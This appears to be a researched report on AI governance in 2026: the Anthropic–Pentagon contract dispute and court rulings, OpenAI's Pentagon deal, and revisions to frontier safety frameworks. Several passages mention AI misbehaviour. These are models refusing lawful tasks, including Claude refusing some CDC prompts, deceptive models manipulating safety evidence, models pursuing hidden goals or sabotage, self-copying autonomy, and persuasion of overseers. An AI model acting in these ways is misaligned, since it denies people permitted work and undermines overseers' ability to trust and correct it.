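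Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that fully autonomous weapons lack the judgment of trained troops and need guardrails that "don't exist today". He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. If later tests showed that they were, Anthropic could drop this limit and justifiably call the change a correction, because it had said beforehand what would change its mind.

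Anthropic argued that surveillance law had not kept up with technology. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of a million phones, its analysts could follow a few hundred of the owners, while a model could write a file on every one. Better technology makes this worrying use easier, so it will not make the limit on surveillance unnecessary.

### From a standard clause to an ultimatum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Until then, officials and suppliers had negotiated the scope of each contract. Now a negotiator who accepted a supplier's limits would be departing from Hegseth's instruction.

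Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, under which the government can compel companies to supply it. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

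Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then issued an order to designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

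On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

#### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
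|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused contract terms |
| Whether Claude was a risk | No evidence of one | The Pentagon could reasonably think so |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's case was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not do this, because a deployed Claude model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison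 a future version. Lin concluded that the designation was retaliation for the company's public statements and violated the First Amendment. She also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court saw this as a dispute about a contract. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), it recounted that the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

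The two judges seem to have had different failures in mind. Lin's findings about access address the fear that a company will switch off a model from outside, but not the fear that the model will refuse a task because of how it was trained, which can happen without anyone at the company acting. The government had a small example of this in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it relies on a model, though a test may miss a rare one. But any company's model could have this problem, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude is technically no riskier than its rivals.

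On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law, but Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that Congress's own words show it had different threats in mind. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request and warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

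The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors. The Pentagon was not waiting for the courts, and in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

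### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day that Hegseth cut off Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that observers suspected OpenAI's guarantees were weaker or even ineffective, because Hegseth had just refused to give Anthropic the same guarantees.

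OpenAI published parts of the contract the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract's prohibition is narrower. It lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

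The red line has no exceptions, while the contract forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy forbids. If the Pentagon changes its policy, its obligations to OpenAI change too, without any amendment to the contract.

#### Which version of the directive counts

A contract can avoid this problem by naming a dated version of the policy. OpenAI says in a published Q&A that its contract does this by referring to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits.

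The published contract language only partly supports this. It names "DoD Directive 3000.09 (dtd 25 January 2023)", the current version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the date appears in the sentence that requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the dated reference shows what both sides meant by "policy" throughout. The Pentagon's lawyers could answer that the drafters knew how to specify a date, since they did so in one sentence but not in the one before it. The Pentagon has the better argument based on the published text. OpenAI's own answers, which the Pentagon did not sign, would probably count for less in court than the contract. An unpublished clause might still tie every reference to the 2023 version,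 and if so, OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing it.

The Pentagon was due to issue a new directive in September 2026, so the question is a practical one. If the weapons sentence does follow current policy, possible changes would work out as follows:

| Change in a new directive | Limit on directing weapons | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|
| More weapons skip the review by senior officials | Looser: a weapon may act without the approval it now needs | Stays |
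| "Human judgment" gives way to "chain of command" | Looser: little or nothing in policy would require human control | Stays |
| Less retesting after software updates | No change | The 2023 standard probably still applies |
| A person must approve every target | Tighter | Stays |

A swarm of drones that hunts for vehicles across a province, with an OpenAI model assigning the targets, would need the senior review today. If a new directive exempted such swarms when a general has authorised the mission, the Pentagon could field the swarm without that review and still comply with the sentence on weapons, because its policy would no longer require any approval beyond the general's. It would still have to test the swarm rigorously.

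The last row of the table shows the advantage of a clause without a date. If Congress or the Pentagon tightened the rules, OpenAI's contract would become stricter too. A better clause would refer to the 2023 version or any later one, whichever is stricter.

However, fixing the date would help less than it seems to. OpenAI's contract depends on the word "control", but the 2023 directive asks for human judgment and hardly ever requires "human control". Its drafters deleted several mentions of "control". Read strictly, the contract might not stop an OpenAI model from directing an approved autonomous weapon even under today's directive.

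#### Limits outside the wording

Besides relying on the contract's wording, OpenAI runs the models on cloud servers, keeps control of its safety filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the agreement does not cover.

Restricting the model to the cloud prevents a drone that has lost its radio link from using it. The restriction is a weaker safeguard for software at headquarters, because a model on a distant server could choose targets and send orders to a hundred drones for as long as the link held. The filters might catch that, and they give OpenAI a way to see and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic never had with Claude Gov. How well the filters work on classified tasks is not public.

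#### The amendment of 2 March

Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced new terms that forbid the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted that this covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. It also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that the additions followed widespread criticism and that the company's muddled messages that week had raised further questions.

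The amendment was still an improvement. The first version banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, in line with existing law. The new terms specifically mention buying data, which is close to what worried Anthropic. They do not rule out surveillance that is not "intentional" or "deliberate", such as when a search aimed at foreigners turns up Americans' messages. But they show that the Pentagon will agree to prohibit a specific act, and OpenAI did not obtain a similar limit on weapons.

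### How the government applies pressure

Anthropic could have borne the loss of its Pentagon agreement, which was worth up to $200 million over two years. The designation and accompanying orders threatened far more because they reached its other customers. The company told the court that they could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. A supplier may not survive losing every customer that also sells to the military. Lin's ruling removed most of that threat for the moment, but other companies have seen that the government is willing to make it.

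The January strategy puts less visible pressure on companies. Once every contract has to allow any lawful use, a company with stricter rules must make an exception for the Pentagon or leave the market. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so each company also knows that a rival may accept terms it refuses.

NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, made it standing policy that agencies must stop vendors from disabling AI systems the government relies on, and must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy.

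The first order has a sound military reason, since no army would buy a missile that its manufacturer could switch off in flight. The order would have changed little for Claude Gov, which Anthropic could not switch off. It could affect OpenAI more, because OpenAI runs its models on the cloud and updates the filters itself. If a new filter blocked a lawful request during an operation, officials might see that as a vendor disabling a system. OpenAI also says that it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, which would end the Pentagon's access to the model. The government could insist on a long handover, as it did with Anthropic, but the Pentagon could then keep using the model for months after a breach.

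The second order makes it harder for a company to keep a consistent policy. A company that objects once may be able to settle the matter quietly, but one that holds to the same published rule in every negotiation would repeatedly be acting against the order's policy.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth put the government's case most bluntly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no say over a company's terms of service, which may change with its owners or chief executive. A military that buys from ten suppliers could also be bound by ten different sets of rules.

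Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If so, a commander facing incoming missiles might have had to call Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote in March that its limits concern broad areas of use and that no private company should take part in operational decisions.

Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from studying how its models behave and where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Helicopter makers similarly tell customers how much weight their machines can lift. Anthropic added that nobody was forcing the Pentagon to buy Claude, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In an open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, national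 security and business leaders wrote that supply-chain designations exist to keep out foreign adversaries, and that using one on an American company for declining to remove safeguards is a "category error".

The government is right that a supplier should have no say in decisions made during an operation, and Anthropic agrees. The government's argument is much weaker against limits that both sides can read before they sign. If the Pentagon rejects such terms and buys elsewhere, which Lin noted is its undisputed right, no supplier has vetoed anything. The government's argument would be stronger if every capable supplier refused the same use, because a few companies would then decide what an elected government could do.

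Anthropic has a better case on weapons than on surveillance because it knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude makes mistakes. It has no such expertise on how much surveillance a democracy should allow, although it can still decline to supply Claude for that purpose.

"Any lawful use" is also less democratic than it sounds. Congress passed the main surveillance laws, so a supplier who accepts the phrase is deferring to legislators on surveillance. But apart from the law of war, most of the limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite with one signature, so on weapons the supplier is deferring to its own customer. A statute would address both complaints, because it would bind the Pentagon and spare the military a different rule from each company. The relevant bills were still drafts in the summer of 2026.

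### What staff protests achieved

By April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, and about a dozen people resigned. Within three months, Google met most of their demands by announcing the end of the contract and publishing its pledge. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and American forces used Maven in the Iran war. The protest changed Google's conduct for almost seven years but had little visible effect on the programme.

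Google staff achieved less in 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London had sought to join a trade union, partly because Google had deleted the pledge, but Google did not restore it.

Microsoft's staff had a better result the same year. They had protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them. In September 2025, the company cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper's evidence was probably the immediate cause, because it let Microsoft cite a breach of its terms of service, but the protests had kept attention on the contract.

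In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It was unusual for staff to support a competitor in court. Two of the three judges ruled for the Pentagon despite the brief. OpenAI's employees may also have contributed to the criticism that led to the new surveillance terms, though outsiders can't separate their influence from that of customers and the press.

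Employees have less leverage than they had in 2018. Google was giving up one small contract then, and the Pentagon had not yet threatened to punish a supplier for refusing. A company whose staff now demand a ban on weapons work has to weigh their anger against the risk of losing its other customers too.

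## Company safety frameworks and their revisions

A company's frontier safety framework sets out what the company itself must do before it trains or releases a more dangerous model, whereas its ban on weapons work restricts its customers. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have since revised them. Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when it withdrew its promise to stop training models if its safeguards fell behind.

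### How a framework works

A framework usually starts with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do. The company tests each new model against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in the strictest cases, before training it further.

One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model's ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Testers can estimate this by comparing how far people get on related tasks with and without the model. For models past this threshold, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists filters that block dangerous answers, controls on which users may bypass the filters, and rewards for people who find ways around them. It also lists security against theft of the model's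 weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief could run the model without filters.

Nobody can read every answer a model gives or approve every step that thousands of agents take. Under a safety framework, people therefore use test results to decide earlier, when the model is to be trained or released, whether to go ahead. The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons is similar, except that the officials who conduct it don't sell the weapons. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide.

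Decisions under a company's safety framework depend on evidence, and AI now helps to produce some of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misalignment in models such as Claude. In its safety policy, the company also warns that once AI can do much of the research behind such assessments, a deceptive model might manipulate the evidence.

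Microsoft has drafted rules for its models rather than for the company. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when the company published it in September, so for now the ranking describes only how Microsoft wants its models to behave. The company plans to develop models under a revised version from 2027.

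### Anthropic's duty to pause

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. The 2023 policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up, a clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has since issued eight more versions:

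| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; tests every six months instead of three; downgrades an autonomy threshold | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two | Mostly clearer |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the general duty to pause; adds risk reports, public goals and conditional clauses | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
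| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause | Little |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets a trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Current version, with an updated AI research threshold | Mixed |

The 2024 revision looks partly like a correction. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses during the first year, including a round of tests finished three days late. It concluded that testing every three months had pushed teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones, and it doubled the interval to six months. The drafters might well have accepted that reason in 2023, though missing a deadline by three days doesn't clearly justify adding three months between tests.

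Anthropic also loosened its rule on models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. It decided that the level of this ability it had first chosen did not call for stricter safeguards, so reaching that level now led to more testing instead. The stated reason, though, concerned the danger itself and not the company's convenience.

#### Changes just before a threshold

Companies have sometimes revised a rule just before a new model would have had to meet it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so Anthropic had to protect its model weights against theft by most other employees. A new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3.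 Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have reflected a realistic view of what a young company could defend against, but Anthropic met an easier version of the standard when it first needed it.

The second case is less clear. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole scheme. Anthropic had presumably been drafting it for months, and still published a report on sabotage risks from Opus 4.6 that met much of the old rule's requirements. But the company knew when it replaced the rule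 that a model might soon trigger it.

Anthropic also changed how it measures AI's effect on its own research. In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In the July version, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The new threshold is probably higher, because the fastest rate in a period is at least as high as the average. For example, if progress averaged 10 points a year but its fastest sustained rate was 15, the threshold would rise from 20 points a year to 30.

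The July version also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed, which makes the threshold easier to meet. It took effect a week before 15 July, the cut-off date for the models that outside reviewers later examined. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by that date. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the private version of the Risk Report. The public version put the factor at less than 2. Measured against a slower baseline, the same progress might have given a factor above 2.

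### What replaced the duty

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, these recommendations include security strong enough to stop most well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. An auditor could check whether Anthropic carries out these plans, but the company may train the next model even if the projects fail to deliver the recommended security.

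Anthropic reasoned that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

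In return, Anthropic agreed to report more. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an outside expert must review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also keeps a public list of safety goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal method that finds at least as many ways past its weapons filters as all the participants in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal is more specific than most promises in this field, but the goals on the list are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic assessed the result itself.

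The new arrangement also gives more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. Since April, the trust has been able to ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve. But Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus.

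#### Was it a broken promise?

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders criticized the revision, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. An Anthropic employee defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The drafters therefore foresaw this reason for a revision and left room for it, which is the best evidence that the revision was a correction.

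But Anthropic had given people a different impression. A critic who commented on the LessWrong copy of the essay recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding the company to a mast, like Ulysses among the sirens. The essay concedes that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic was responsible for it. The promise also helped the company in the meantime. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another.

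Even on Anthropic's own terms, the revision went further than it had to. The old policy's warning covered a situation in which rivals failed to keep similar commitments and Anthropic judged that it should respond. Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause until a pause threatened to put it behind careless rivals, and then explained why it was using the exception. Instead it removed the duty in advance. The change therefore weakened the commitment, though attentive readers of the old policy had reason to expect it.

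### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a living document. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. The company replaced this version in April 2025.

| Subject | 2023 | 2025 | Effect |
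|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only at medium risk or lower, after safeguards | A highly capable model may go out if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Probably looser |
| Persuasion | A tracked risk | Left to terms of service and monitoring | Looser |
| AI that improves itself | Part of a broader category | A category of its own | Tighter |
| Misaligned models inside the company | Hardly covered | Covered prominently | Tighter |
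| A rival's risky release | No clause | OpenAI may lower its own requirements | Looser |

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework limited the risk that remained after safeguards, so OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its filters worked well enough. The 2025 revision replaced the fixed limit on a risk score with a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient. Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger than it was, reporting that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new standard as a stronger requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, disagrees. It praises the clearer structure and the new material on misalignment, but notes that the sections on safeguards hardly specify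 how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

OpenAI dropped persuasion because it no longer met the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to the old definition of critical risk, a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interest. Such a model would matter for human control because it could persuade the people deciding whether to release it.

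OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safety requirements in a capability area if a rival releases a model with high or critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI argues that its safeguards achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere.

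The duty to announce an adjustment is a real safeguard, because a company that has to explain itself in public will probably use the clause less often. The requirement to stay ahead of the rival is much weaker, because OpenAI could meet it with poor filters if the rival had none.

OpenAI made these changes three months before it released ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as highly capable in biology. It launched that system with extra safeguards and didn't use the clause on rivals, so the revision had no obvious effect on the release.

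In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation", but the new document has a section on harmful manipulation, a risk that overlaps with the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

### Google DeepMind's framework

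The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, set thresholds, which the company calls critical capability levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model approached a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or release, or take other measures such as more precise tests. This commitment was weaker than Anthropic's at the time, because Google could choose the other measures instead of pausing.

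The second version of Google's framework, in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each threshold. It also required a company governance body to approve the safety case for any model that had reached a threshold before its general release. Google added that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Google had therefore described part of its framework as advice to the industry a year before Anthropic's rewrite.

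That reasoning is stronger for some safeguards than for others. If five companies have equally dangerous models and four guard their weights badly, a thief will steal from one of the four, so the fifth company's expensive security achieves little. But testing a model for deception before using it inside the company protects that company and everyone affected by the model, whether or not rivals do the same.

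In September 2025 Google tightened the framework. The company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Internal use matters because a company can run such a model for months before releasing it.

### What one careless company can do

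All three frameworks now contain terms that depend on rivals, but they start from different places.

| Framework | Starting point | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards required | Requirements may fall after a rival's unsafe release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Some safeguards recommended to the industry | Google's adoption may depend on others |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No general duty to delay | A duty to delay arises if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are careful |

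Anthropic's two duties to delay apply only to highly capable models, meaning models that could dramatically accelerate research in fields such as AI or weapons. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their level of safety. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but doesn't require any delay.

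The gap lies between the first two cases, where one careless company is enough to free the others from their strictest terms. Suppose four companies are about to develop equally dangerous models, and three of them, including Anthropic, would be willing to wait for better safeguards, but the fourth would not. Anthropic doesn't have a lead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither duty applies. If the fourth company then releases its model without safeguards, OpenAI's clause lets OpenAI relax its terms too.

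That situation is also the most likely one. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is rare, and strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards would be hard to get. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its best judgment. It would be even harder for an outsider to show that the company had judged wrongly.

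### Scoring companies against their promises

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and nine more joined over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

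A zero there may only mean that a company published nothing. Companies have good reason to keep details of their security secret, and the researchers had no access to private evidence. The study therefore measures only whether the public can tell that a company kept a promise, not whether it did.

In May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to publish safety frameworks and define thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with this second promise, although each company sets its own thresholds and could argue that it hasn't reached any of them.

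*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 risk-management criteria from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from things that no AI company did. Most frameworks did not state how much risk the company would accept or at what capability level it would pause development.

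These scores are based on the written frameworks rather than on how companies behave, so a company could score well while ignoring its excellent framework, or badly because its framework is vague, even if it acts carefully. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which would presumably score lower on pausing and higher on reporting.

Complaints about companies' conduct usually concern single releases. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but published no safety information on it until weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could make the accusation only because a missing document is easy to notice, whereas poor testing would have been much harder to show.

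### The delay of November 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research and announced that it had delayed its next model, although its policy did not require a delay.

Zinner reports that Anthropic made the declaration on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch. The company wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

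Outsiders had limited means of checking. METR investigated the question for months with access to private data and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. According to AP's summary (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster.

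On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced several steps that Anthropic had chosen to take:

- It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It had paused general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, explains that this was to let safety and security measures catch up.
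- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.
- It was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.

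Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" before training its next generation of models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. He might extend the six-week delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

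#### How much time it bought

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the group's model, the pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic is continuing its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the pause. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

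The 14-day wait could have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI was accelerating its research. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's forecasting model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect stays small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

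These figures are medians from models with very wide ranges, and they measure only how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment for one AI model, and six weeks of work by more than 100 extra people might achieve much of that while hardly changing the arrival date. A three-day delay would still disappoint anyone who hoped the company was slowing the race.

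### A pause by decision and a pause by rule

Anthropic judged that its safeguards weren't good enough for its next model and delayed training until they improved. The delay resembles what its old policy would have required, but the company had dropped that requirement nine months earlier, and there was no sign that its rivals would stop too.

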